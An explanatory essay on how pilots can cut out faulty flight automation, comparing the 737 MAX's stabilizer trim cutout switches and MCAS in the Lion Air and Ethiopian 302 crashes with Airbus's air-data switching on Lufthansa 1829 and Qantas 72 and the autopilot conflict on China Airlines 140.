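Sources disagree about what the NG's MAIN ELEC switch did. The FAA says it cut out the pilots' commands, and Baker and Gates (2019) found a similar description in flight manuals for their Seattle Times report, *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*. But Lemme shows the switch also cutting power to the motor, and KUOW's *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* describes it as cutting out the motor. Because the NG has only one trim motor, cutting it out would have stopped the automatic trim too.

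Lemme's diagram must be incomplete here, because it has the power relay closing only while a pilot is pressing a thumb switch, which would leave the autopilot with no power to trim. He worked from maintenance manuals and warns that he may have misread them. But the two descriptions are compatible if the flight manuals explain what each switch was for and the diagram shows where it broke the circuit. The NG's checklist also supports Lemme. Baker and Gates say that the procedure of moving both switches seems designed for a motor that runs without a command, and it could stop such a motor only if one of the switches cut its power. MAIN ELEC therefore probably did stop the automatic trim, but Boeing declined to tell the two reporters exactly what the switches did.

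### What Boeing and the FAA said about the change

Boeing told Baker and Gates that crews had always moved both switches to stop a runaway stabilizer, so the new wiring made the switches match the procedure. It said it kept two switches for "commonality of the crew interface". That explains why the MAX still has two, but not why pilots had to lose the ability to stop only the automatic trim.

Putting the switches in series has two advantages. If the contacts of one switch weld together, the other still cuts the power. A pilot who moves only one switch, in a hurry or by mistake, also stops every electrical command to the motor. On the NG, a pilot who moved only AUTOPILOT when the fault was in the thumb switches would not have stopped the motor. One of Lemme's readers suggested that Boeing wanted a backup switch because of how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, but Boeing has not given that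 as its reason.

When the MAX entered service, an FAA board listed the differences from the NG that pilots had to know. Baker and Gates found that its entry for the switches mentioned only the "panel nomenclature", meaning the labels. A pilot moving from the NG would therefore have learned that the switches had new names, but not that one of them had lost its separate function. The loss made no difference to crews who followed the checklist, since they moved both switches on either model, but it would have mattered to a pilot who understood the old wiring and wanted to use that knowledge when the checklist failed.

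### Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018

The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed used the cutout switches successfully, though they knew no more about MCAS than the crew who died the next morning.

According to the Aviation Safety Network, the stick shaker started as the pilots raised the nose for take-off, and at 400 feet the captain's display warned that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The pilots concluded that the captain's display was unreliable, and the copilot flew the aircraft. The automatic trim then moved the nose down three times, and the crew moved the stabilizer trim switches to cutout. They worked through their checklists and continued to Jakarta. The Jakarta Post (2018) reports that the copilot also turned off the autopilot and flew by hand until they landed.

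The crew did not need to know why the stabilizer was moving. The runaway checklist is based on the symptom, and cutting power to the motor stops an electrical runaway whatever is commanding it. Having a second pilot with working instruments must also have helped, because the crew could stop using the ones that gave false readings.

Only the Lion Air crew could fly on after using the cutout, and the stabilizer's position when the power went off is a more likely reason than the number of MCAS commands. If the Lion Air copilot had trimmed most of the way back after each command, the aircraft would have been nearly in trim at the cutout, and the trim wheel would have been easy to turn. The number of commands does not explain the difference, because the Lion Air crew used the cutout after three and the Ethiopian crew after two.

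Indonesia's investigators said that the stick shaker had made the aircraft unairworthy and that the crew should have discontinued the flight. In Jakarta, an engineer flushed the left-hand modules that measure air pressure. This was a reasonable response to the airspeed and altitude faults the crew had reported, but it could not correct an angle-of-attack sensor. By the next morning someone had returned the cutout switches to normal, and MCAS had power again.

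### Ethiopian 302

Flight 302 began its take-off at about 05:38 UTC (8:38 a.m. in Addis Ababa), with the captain flying and the stabilizer at 5.6 units. Just after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right peaked at 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude readings fell below those on the right side.

The captain called for the autopilot twice in the first 20 seconds, and each time the recorder logged an autopilot warning. It engaged at about 1,000 feet and disengaged 33 seconds later, by which time the crew had begun to retract the flaps. Five seconds after that, MCAS made its first command. The Ethiopian bureau's preliminary report gives the stabilizer's position at each step:

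| Time (UTC) | What moved the stabilizer | Trim, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS, for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Thumb switch | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Thumb switch | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | MCAS command with the motor's power off | No movement |
| 05:40:42 to 05:43:11 | Slow drift, cause unknown | 2.3 to 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | Thumb switch, two brief presses | 2.1 to 2.3 |
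| 05:43:20 | MCAS | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The second MCAS command moved the stabilizer almost to the end of its scale. The captain asked the first officer to trim with him, and the thumb switch brought it back to 2.3. At 05:40:35 the first officer called "stab trim cut-out" twice and the captain agreed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives 05:40:37 as the time the switches were moved, based on the cockpit transcript in the final report. MCAS issued its third command four seconds later, but the stabilizer did not move.

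The crew stopped MCAS less than 40 seconds after its first command. But this left the stabilizer at half the setting it had before MCAS acted, and both pilots had to pull on the column to keep the nose up. The engines were still at about 94 percent, the take-off setting, and the throttles did not move for most of the flight. Over the next two and a half minutes, the captain's airspeed reading rose from about 305 knots to 340, the aircraft's maximum operating speed. The right-hand reading was 20 to 25 knots higher. An overspeed warning began at 05:41:20 and continued until the end of the flight.

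At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and asked if he could try it manually. Eight seconds later he said that was not working either. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* points out that "manually" could have meant using the thumb switch or the wheel. A later test during the investigation supports the view that he meant the wheel. Its findings, which Magnis quotes in the pilots' forum post *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, interpret the first officer's words as meaning that the wheel was hard to move.

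At 05:43:04 the captain asked the first officer to pull with him and said the pitch was not enough. Seven seconds later the thumb switch moved the stabilizer up by 0.2 units. The switch works only when the motor has power, so someone must have put the cutout switches back to normal. That also let MCAS use the motor again, and about five seconds after the last press of the thumb switch it ran the stabilizer down to 1.0 units. Both pilots pulled, but the nose kept dropping until it pointed 40 degrees below the horizon. The airspeed on the captain's side reached 458 knots. The aircraft hit a field near Ejere at 05:44, killing all 157 people aboard.

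### Why the trim wheel was hard to turn

Lemme offered an explanation in Satcom Guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019), about three weeks after the crash and before the preliminary report came out. The stabilizer pivots about a third of the way back from its front edge, which is held by the jackscrew. The elevator is attached to the rear, well behind the pivot.

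When a pilot pulls the column, the elevator tilts up and the air pushes the rear of the tail down, which raises the aircraft's nose. The tail works like a seesaw, so the same push also forces the stabilizer's front edge up. To trim nose-up, the pilot has to turn the trim wheel to move the front edge down against that force. Pulling harder on the column therefore makes the wheel harder to turn, even though turning it would remove the need to pull.

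Higher speed makes it worse because the pressure of the oncoming air grows with the square of the indicated airspeed. The pressure rises by about a quarter between 305 and 340 knots. At 340 knots, it is about twice what it would have been at 238 knots, the speed the crew had selected earlier in the climb.

According to the investigators' findings, which Magnis quotes, people in a flight-control test rig could not turn the wheel with one hand. They could turn it with two hands, though awkwardly, using a force of 30 to 40 pounds. The force on flight 302 was presumably higher, because the stabilizer was 2.5 units out of trim at 340 knots and the rig could only simulate 1.5 units. The test contradicts one of Lemme's readers, who argued that the air loads should push the stabilizer back towards its proper position and make the wheel easier to turn.

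The wheel is also slow. A commenter on the FAA's proposal said moving the stabilizer by one degree takes 15 turns. One trim unit is about one degree, so correcting 2.5 units would have taken nearly 40 turns. The force required would have needed two hands, while both pilots were also pulling on the column.

Boeing had known about this since the 707. In 1961 its magazine for airlines described a way to relieve the load, and a 1982 training manual for the 737-200 called it the "roller coaster" technique. The pilot raises the nose well above the horizon with the elevator, relaxes the pull on the column and cranks the wheel while the nose drops, then repeats this until the aircraft is in trim. A passage from the NG's training manual, which Lemme also reproduces, warns that turning the wheel may take both pilots and that in extreme cases they may need to relieve the air loads, but it doesn't describe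 the roller coaster technique.

The technique needs height and enough elevator control to raise the nose. Flight 302's captain was already saying that he could not raise the nose enough. Slowing down would have reduced the load. The NG manual advises changing speed towards the speed at which the aircraft would be in trim, but that speed is higher when the stabilizer is set too far nose-down, so slowing down also increases the pull needed on the column.

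### Would the old switches have saved flight 302?

Lemme told Baker and Gates that if Boeing had kept the NG's switches, it could have instructed pilots after the Lion Air crash to move only the AUTOPILOT switch. That would have stopped MCAS and kept the thumb switches working. "There's no doubt in my mind that they would have been fine," he said of the Ethiopian crew. Lemme had left Boeing 22 years earlier and had no part in developing the MAX, according to The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations*.

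The flight recorder data support part of this. At 05:43:11, with the captain's display showing about 340 knots, two brief presses of the thumb switch moved the stabilizer. The motor could therefore still overcome a load that the first officer apparently could not. Earlier, starting at 05:40:28, the thumb switch had moved the stabilizer 1.9 units in about eight seconds. At that rate, the crew could have corrected the remaining 2.5 units in a little over ten seconds, or in about 14 seconds at the slower rate recorded on Lion Air 610.

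Boeing replied that pilots should not deviate from a long-established procedure, which has them move both switches on the NG and the MAX alike. An NG crew following that procedure would also have lost the use of its thumb switches. Dennis Tajer, a 737 captain and spokesman for American Airlines' pilots' union, and a veteran 737 test pilot told Baker and Gates that they knew of no procedure for using only one switch. Lemme agrees there was none. His claim therefore depends on both the old wiring and a new instruction that Boeing would have had to write.

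Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, objected to such an instruction. He said a pilot who is pulling with 80 to 100 pounds of force is poor at troubleshooting and needs something instinctive to do. A reader of Lemme's blog argued similarly that, with the autopilot off, the crew can't know whether the false command comes from the computers or the thumb switches, so the quickest response is to cut both. If the motor itself is at fault, the crew has to remove all its power.

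These are good reasons for telling pilots to move both switches first, but not for removing the separate functions. With the NG's wiring, a crew can still move both switches in one simple action and diagnose the problem later. If the wheel is then too hard to turn, they can switch MAIN ELEC back on, leave AUTOPILOT off, and trim with the thumb switches. This is a more modest version of Lemme's argument, and it fits what happened on flight 302 better. The crew restored the power two and a half minutes after cutting it, and on the MAX they could not do that without also restoring it to MCAS.

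Even so, Lemme is too certain. When the crew had the motor back, they pressed the thumb switch only briefly and gained 0.2 units. MCAS could not have acted while either pilot held the switch, so about ten seconds of steady pressure would have brought the aircraft close to trim even with the MAX's wiring. They may have expected the switch to do little, or been unable to keep a thumb on it while pulling so hard on the column. With the AUTOPILOT switch off, the brief presses would not have led to another MCAS command, and the crew would have had more time to try again. But they would still have been flying too fast at a high power setting, with a shaking column and conflicting airspeed readings. The French accident bureau, BEA (2023), accepts MCAS's part in the crash but argues that the final report should have analysed the crew's performance more fully, especially their actions before MCAS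 activated.

A note at the bottom of the MAX's checklist also said that pilots could use the electric trim to reduce the forces on the control column before moving the switches to cutout. Boeing and the FAA emphasised this note after Lion Air 610, and Ethiopian Airlines added the revised procedure to its manual in November 2018. The Ethiopian crew moved the switches with the stabilizer at 2.3 units. Another ten seconds on the thumb switch beforehand would probably have let them turn the trim wheel by hand. The order of the two actions therefore mattered a great deal on the MAX, and the crew had to get it right while MCAS kept lowering the nose. An AUTOPILOT switch would have let them do the two in either order.

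### Why the FAA refused to separate the switches again

Many people asked the FAA in 2020 to restore the NG's arrangement. Others wanted a dedicated MCAS off switch, with a guard, a light and a warning sound. The FAA refused both requests, arguing that the redesigned software automatically switches MCAS off when it detects certain failures. In those cases the pilots have no reason to touch the console switches, and their thumb switches keep working. Pressing a thumb switch no longer resets MCAS so that it can issue another command. If the software fails to stop a false command, the pilots can still use the runaway stabilizer checklist, which ends with grabbing and holding the trim wheel.

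Two people proposed instead that crews extend the flaps, since MCAS works only when the flaps are fully retracted. The FAA replied that the new software made this unnecessary and that extending flaps at high speed could damage them and make the aircraft harder to control. On flight 302, extending the flaps would probably have come too late, because the aircraft was already flying very fast when the crew cut power to the stabilizer trim motor.

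The FAA also had to show that the wheel was an adequate backup, since pilots who use the cutout have nothing else to trim with. It attributed the high forces on flight 302 to a badly mis-set stabilizer combined with excessive speed. With Boeing and other authorities, it calculated how the force on the wheel varies with air pressure and with how far the stabilizer is out of trim. It also tested the strength of men and women of different builds, then flew the aircraft at speeds up to the operating limit, with the stabilizer farther out of trim than any failure of the new MCAS could put it. It concluded that turning the wheel did not take exceptional skill or strength. The revised checklist includes steps that reduce column and wheel forces, and pilots now learn techniques for turning the wheel.

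This addresses the problem on flight 302 fairly well. One bad sensor can no longer move the stabilizer to the position that crew faced, and pilots can control the plane's pitch with the column alone after the worst error the software allows. However, the FAA's tests stopped at the maximum operating speed, which flight 302 exceeded, and the FAA's answer gives no force measurement to compare with the 30 to 40 pounds measured in the investigators' rig.

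The argument covers a false angle-of-attack reading and a faulty flight control computer, because the software can detect both. It doesn't cover faults outside the computers, such as a thumb switch that has jammed closed or a motor that runs without a command, because software can't stop them. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer doesn't apply to these faults either, so how far the stabilizer travels depends on how soon the pilots stop it. If a thumb switch is stuck, pulling on the column still interrupts the command, because the column cutout works when MCAS isn't operating. If the motor runs without a command, the pilots have to cut its power or hold the trim wheel.

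The NG's switches would offer no great advantage with a jammed thumb switch or a runaway motor, because the pilots could not rely on their electric trim in either case. The old AUTOPILOT switch would help if a short circuit put a false signal on the wires between the computers and that switch, because the pilots could cut off the automatic commands and go on trimming by thumb. With the MAX's switches, they have to hold the thumb switch until the aircraft is in trim, cut the power, and use the trim wheel for the rest of the flight. The FAA considers that acceptable, and it probably is when the stabilizer is near its proper setting, but it is more work, and the checklist also prohibits using the autopilot afterwards.

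## Airbus: removing a false protection by switching off its data

Airbus flight controls automatically lower the nose at a high angle of attack (AOA). Pilots have no equivalent of the 737's cutout switches for this function, because it works through the same computers and actuators as their own controls. If a false AOA reading triggers it, they can switch off the units that supply the reading. As with the cooling-water valve, this works only if the automated layer stops acting when it loses its data, and Airbus designed its flight controls to do that.

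### A limit that pilots can't pull through

On the Airbus A320 and A330 families, a pilot steers with a sidestick that has no mechanical link to the elevators. Computers read the stick's position and send electrical commands to hydraulic actuators, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. The pilot's manual commands therefore pass through software, which can limit their effect.

How much the flight control system limits the pilot depends on the control law, the set of rules that turns stick movements into commands. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes three laws on the A330. The A321, a stretched A320, has three laws with the same names.

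| Control law | High-AOA protection | Other protections | Sidestick in pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | On | Limits on pitch, bank, speed and g-forces | Commands a manoeuvre, or an AOA while the protection is active |
| Alternate | Off | Some remain, with different logic | Commands a manoeuvre |
| Direct | Off | None | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick |

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, explains how the A321's protection works. It uses two angles of attack, AlphaProt and the higher AlphaMax. When the autopilot is off and the measured angle of attack reaches AlphaProt, the protection takes effect and the sidestick commands an angle of attack. The computers aim for AlphaProt if the pilot releases the stick, and pulling it fully back raises the target to AlphaMax, the upper limit. In a real emergency, this lets a frightened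 pilot pull as hard as possible without stalling the wing.

Both angles fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. The protection also stops the automatic trim from moving further nose-up than it was when the protection took effect.

The A321 has three AOA sensors, each connected to its own air data reference unit (ADR), which also supplies airspeed and altitude. The elevator computers compare each unit's AOA with the mean of all three and reject any unit whose value differs too much from it. As long as units 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers use only those two in their calculations.

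The test fails if two sensors agree on a wrong value. Suppose two are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5. The mean is 3.5, so the correct sensor is 2 degrees away from it and each stuck sensor is only 1 degree away. When two sensors share the same error, the correct one is always twice as far from the mean, so the test rejects it first.

### Lufthansa 1829

Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people aboard, took off from Bilbao for Munich in rain at 07:48 on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, sensors 1 and 2 froze. The flight recorder shows them stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, while Airbus's analysis gives 4.5.

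The frozen readings did no harm at first because they were below AlphaProt. As the aircraft climbed towards 31,000 feet, its Mach number rose, which lowered AlphaProt towards the readings. The commander noticed that the band marking the protection on his speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the climb from about 800 to 500 feet per minute so that the aircraft could accelerate. Accelerating is sensible when a stall seems near, but the extra speed lowered AlphaProt further.

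At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. AlphaProt was then 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the frozen AOA reading. With the autopilot engaged, the protection does not act until the AOA is one degree above AlphaProt, so disengaging the autopilot immediately activated the protection.

The computers lowered the nose. Normally this would reduce the AOA and the protection would ease off, but the frozen reading did not change. Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the pitch still went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down, and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he said that the aircraft was barely responding. The commander took over and pulled the stick fully back, and by 08:05:20 the aircraft was level at 27,000 feet.

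The aircraft stayed level only while the commander held the stick about two-thirds of the way back. He had some control left because AlphaMax was still above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees. When the autopilot went off, AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees, but the 1.3-degree margin shrank as the aircraft gained speed in the descent. If AlphaMax had fallen below 4.5, even full back-stick would have commanded a lower angle than the computers were reading, and the nose would have kept going down. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reports that EASA, the European aviation safety agency, warned of this worst case.

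The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, at 08:04:54, about a minute after the nose began to drop. The rejection did not start the descent, since the computers were already using only units 1 and 2. The third sensor was there to expose an error in the other two, but the comparison discarded it.

In principle, slowing down would have raised AlphaProt back above the frozen reading. But the crew had good reason not to try, because their display showed them already flying too slowly.

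### Fifty-four minutes to find the right switch

The crew checked that their airspeed was correct and searched the quick reference handbook, but found no procedure that fitted. They then worked through the possibilities by text message with the airline's technicians on the ground. The aircraft had automatically sent the technicians the AOA values from all three units at 08:11.

| Local time | Step | Who proposed it | Result |
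|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after levelling off | Reset the two flight augmentation computers, one at a time | Crew | No change |
| 08:36 | Switch off ADR 3 | Technicians | No change, so the crew switched it back on |
| 08:52 | Switch off ADR 1 and ADR 2 if the problem continues | Technicians | Crew did not do this |
| 08:59 | Switch off ADR 2 only | Technicians, at 08:57 | Alternate law, and the commander could release the stick |

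The crew first switched off sensor 3's unit, the healthy one, after a fault message named the sensor and technicians suggested switching off its unit if necessary. This changed nothing because the elevator computers had already rejected it. The technicians then looked at the transmitted values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen.

Switching off ADR 2 brought back the automatic trim and the autopilot. The earlier reset, which had seemed useless, probably helped. According to the BFU, it left the flight augmentation computers with two usable units once ADR 2 was off, and the autopilot could then engage. The crew used the rest of the flight to learn how the systems now worked and landed safely at 09:49.

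### Why a computer with less data gives the pilot more control

A protection that can override the pilot needs data that the computers can check. When certain failures prevent the computers from providing the protection reliably enough, they change to a simpler control law, as the ATSB explains for the A330. On the A321, ADR 3 had already been rejected, so switching off ADR 2 left the elevator computers with only one ADR and no other to compare it with.

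That one unit was ADR 1, whose sensor was also frozen, so the elevator computers' only remaining AOA reading was false. The commander still regained full control because alternate law does not use that reading to limit the stick. The step would have worked even if no one knew which sensors were wrong.

Airbus based its emergency procedure on this. On 8 December 2014, it told A320-family operators that if an unwanted protection pushed the nose down, crews should switch off two of the three ADRs and leave one on. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014) did the same for the A330 and A340.

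After the switch to alternate law, the stick still moves the elevators through the computers and actuators. In pitch it works much as before, and with the stick centred the computers hold the flight path. The pilot loses the guarantee that pulling fully back can't stall the wing. On the A330, a stall warning replaces that protection and sounds at a lower angle of attack than in normal law, but it only warns, so the pilot has to lower the nose.

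A frozen sensor on the one unit left running would not bring the protection back, but it could make the stall warning useless, because a vane stuck at 4.5 degrees can't register a rising angle of attack. The crew also lose two sources of airspeed and altitude, even if both were accurate. The A330's standby instruments measure airspeed and altitude separately, so the pilots can still check their remaining unit against them.

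### Sensors that freeze together

This A321 had a third sensor, which some critics wanted on the 737 MAX, but it did not prevent the descent. The extra sensor helps when only one sensor fails, but ice can affect several at once.

When Airbus designed the A320's logic, it identified the possibility that two ADRs would supply wrong AOA data at the same time. The ATSB reports that Airbus's later safety assessment for the A330 and A340 put the chance of this below one in a billion per flight hour, using failure analyses from the makers of the air data units. That figure is plausible for two electronic units failing independently, but it is far too low for AOA vanes, which can fail together because they fly through the same rain and then the same freezing air.

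An earlier warning came in November 2008, when AOA sensors 1 and 2 on an A320 stopped moving soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. It crashed near Perpignan, France, later in the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered the sensor bodies when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and it froze in flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014) describes another case, in which all the AOA sensors on an Airbus with conic mounting plates became blocked during a climb. The autopilot disconnected and the protection activated as the Mach number rose.

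EASA had responded to the problem on the A330 and A340 in 2012 with an emergency procedure for a false protection. It later ordered airlines to fit flat plates and, once the known cause was gone, to remove the procedure from the flight manual (EASA, 2014). An error in Airbus's fitting instructions led mechanics to install some plates incorrectly, which slightly altered the measured angle. Both aircraft types needed the procedure again in December 2014. Keeping it would have been safer, because it works whatever has blocked the sensors.

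The cause of the blockage on Lufthansa 1829 was harder to establish. The manufacturer examined all three sensors with a BFU investigator present and found no dirt, damage or defect that explained it. Any ice would have melted long before the examination. Airbus had described its December procedure as provisional. A few months later, EASA's *Navigation* (2015) replaced the agency's emergency order for the A320 family with one requiring new AOA sensors. Better sensors make a simultaneous freeze less likely, but they don't change what the comparison does when two sensors agree on a wrong value.

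### Qantas 72: a filter with a gap at 1.2 seconds

On Qantas flight 72, only one of three sources was wrong, and only for moments at a time. The A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people aboard. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 of its three air data inertial reference units began to send brief false values, or spikes. Each unit combines an air data reference (ADR) with an inertial reference part, which tracks position and movement. Unit 1's false angle of attack (AOA) readings reached 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.

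The A330's flight control computers had a filter for such errors. They normally used the average of AOA sensors 1 and 2, and checked the readings from all three sensors 25 times a second.

1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle of the three values, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computers rejected that sensor's ADR for the rest of the flight and then used the other two.
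3. If the difference ended sooner, the computers returned to the current average of sensors 1 and 2 when the 1.2 seconds were up. They accepted the first new value without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

A single short spike did no harm, and neither did a constant error. But if one short spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when the hold ended, the second was not filtered out. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees is about 26, far above the protection's threshold.

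Airbus had added the hold to solve another problem with voting. During a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, two sensors on one side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the other side. The redesigned filter handled that case but introduced the gap. ATSB found that Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests had all missed the gap. Qantas 72 was the only known flight, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, on which the gap led the computers to move the controls.

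At 12:42:27 the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, two-thirds of their full travel in that direction. The AOA protection contributed 4 degrees, and the other 6 came from a separate function that counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed. The captain pulled back on the stick within about a second, but it had no effect for nearly two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its cruising altitude.

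The abrupt movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Fifty of the injured had been sitting without a seat belt, and at least 36 of those hit the overhead fittings. The aircraft lost 400 feet in a second, milder pitch-down at 12:45:08.

### What the Qantas crew could switch off

The A330 has separate OFF buttons on the overhead panel for the two parts of each air data inertial reference unit. Pressing the button for ADR 1, the air data part of the first unit, would probably have prevented the second pitch-down, since the flight control computers would have had only the two consistent readings from the other units. The captain would have kept normal law and its protections, because those two units were working properly.

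Nothing directed the crew to that button at the time. The faulty unit marked its inertial data as invalid but sent its false air data as valid, so the fault light and the first messages concerned the inertial part. The crew followed those messages and moved a switch that changed the source of attitude and heading on the captain's display, but all three air data units remained connected to the flight control computers.

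In the two minutes between the first false data and the first pitch-down, the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes, 10 stall warnings and 7 overspeed warnings. New messages kept moving to the top of the screen, and the crew could not work through them. A message that called for switching off ADR 1 first appeared at 13:13, half an hour after the first pitch-down, and investigators could not tell how long it stayed on the display. On advice from the airline's maintenance centre, the crew switched off one of the three primary flight control computers at 13:20, but this had no effect on the warnings.

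By then the second pitch-down had caused enough faults in the flight control computers to force the aircraft into alternate law, and it had also disabled the automatic trim. The captain trimmed by hand and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia at 13:32. Alternate law gave less protection against another pitch-down than it would have on Lufthansa 1829. It removed the 4 degrees of elevator that the AOA protection had added, but the function that had added 6 degrees also works in alternate law at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up, so the crew's fear of a third pitch-down was reasonable.

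Airbus issued a crew procedure for this failure and later redesigned the filter so that false data from any one unit could not affect it, according to the ATSB (2011). The same kind of fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, without a pitch-down.

### Is switching off the data a good cutout?

Switching off the data works well for a fault that persists. After flight 1829's crew switched off ADR 2, the commander had the sidestick, the elevators and the automatic trim, whereas a 737 MAX crew who use their cutout must trim by turning a wheel by hand. The method needed no new hardware, because the ADR buttons already existed for isolating failed units. A crew can also get out of normal law without working out which sensor is wrong.

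The crew have to recognise that the protection is acting on false data. From the stick alone, a false activation is hard to distinguish from a real approach to a stall. If the crew switch off the data during a real one, they remove the protection that would have saved them. The Lufthansa crew had time to check their speed and ask for help because the commander could hold the aircraft level. If AlphaMax had fallen a little further, they would have had to find the solution while descending.

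A button that selected alternate law directly would keep the good airspeed and altitude data and be easier to understand. It would also be easier to press by mistake or in a panic, and the crew would still have to decide whether the protection was wrong. The crew of flight 1829 spent most of the 54 minutes finding out what to do, and crews now have a written procedure for that. A new button would save little more than the time it takes to press two existing buttons.

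Neither arrangement would have helped much with the first pitch-down on Qantas 72. The crew had only two minutes beforehand to identify the faulty unit amid contradictory warnings. The false command then lasted less than two seconds, too short a time for a pilot to reach the overhead panel and switch the unit off, so the filter has to keep brief false data from moving the elevators.

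## China Airlines 140: an autopilot that did not yield to force

The Airbus A300-600R, an older design than the A320, has a control column instead of a sidestick. A pilot who pushed the column hard enough could move the elevators against the autopilot. The pilots of Lufthansa 1829 had no such override against their aircraft's protection. On 26 April 1994, a first officer approaching Nagoya, Japan, pushed the column this hard for half a minute while the autopilot moved the stabilizer in the opposite direction. He then switched the autopilot off, and less than a minute later the aircraft crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

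### A hundred seconds

The first officer of China Airlines flight 140, from Taipei to Nagoya, was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever at 11:14:05 UTC (8:14 p.m. in Nagoya). This lever selects go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away under high thrust. It is just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves the same way as fingers closing around the knob. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* that this design had contributed to the mistake.

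The captain noticed that go-around mode was engaged and told the first officer to disengage it. The first officer pushed the column and reduced thrust a little, but the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. At 11:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not determine which pilot, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the path. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

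| Time (UTC) | Event | Altitude (feet) | Stabilizer (degrees nose-up) | Elevator (degrees nose-down) | Pitch (degrees nose-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | 1,070 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 11:14:18 | Both autopilots engaged | 1,040 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 11:14:37 | Stabilizer close to its limit | 880 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 11:14:49 | First officer disengages the autopilots | 700 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 5.5 |
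| 11:14:57 | Thrust increases automatically | 570 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| 11:15:03 | Captain takes control | 500 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| 11:15:11 | Captain applies go-around thrust | 600 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 21.5 |
| 11:15:31 | Top of the climb | 1,730 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 43.8 |

At first, pushing seemed to work. The first officer reduced thrust further, and by 11:14:26 the aircraft was descending again. The captain told him to keep pushing and pointed out twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The cockpit recorder picked up three clicks of the trim thumb switch, probably from the first officer trying to relieve the force on the column. The switch had no effect because the A300 disables it while an autopilot is engaged.

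Two seconds after disengaging the autopilots, the first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The speed had dropped to 127 knots by 11:14:57. When the angle of attack passed 11.5 degrees, it triggered alpha floor, a stall protection that automatically applies full thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so the extra thrust also raised the nose, increasing the pitch to 18 degrees.

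The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft began to climb. Eight seconds later he gave up on the landing and increased thrust again. The nose rose to nearly 53 degrees, the speed fell below 90 knots and the wing stalled. The aircraft hit the ground beside the runway at 11:15:45.

### How the stabilizer beat the elevator

A torque limiter connected each autopilot's actuator to the flight controls. If a pilot pushed the column with more than about 20 kilograms of force, the limiter released the actuator and the elevators followed the column. The autopilot stayed engaged and resumed control of the elevators when the pilot let go.

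The limiter did not affect the stabilizer. With an autopilot engaged, automatic trim moves the stabilizer to relieve the load on the elevators, so the aircraft does not lurch when the autopilot disengages. On flight 140 this made matters worse:

1. The autopilot was trying to climb, and the first officer's push prevented it.
2. The automatic trim responded by moving the stabilizer further nose-up.
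3. The first officer had to push harder to hold the nose down.
4. The aircraft still was not climbing as the autopilot required, so the trim kept moving until it neared its limit.

The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of stabilizer movement has a much larger effect than a degree of elevator movement. For the first few seconds, the elevators cancelled the stabilizer's effect and the aircraft flew almost level. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the FAA's case study of the accident, points out that this also hid the problem. In go-around mode, the A300 had nothing comparable to the 737's column cutout.

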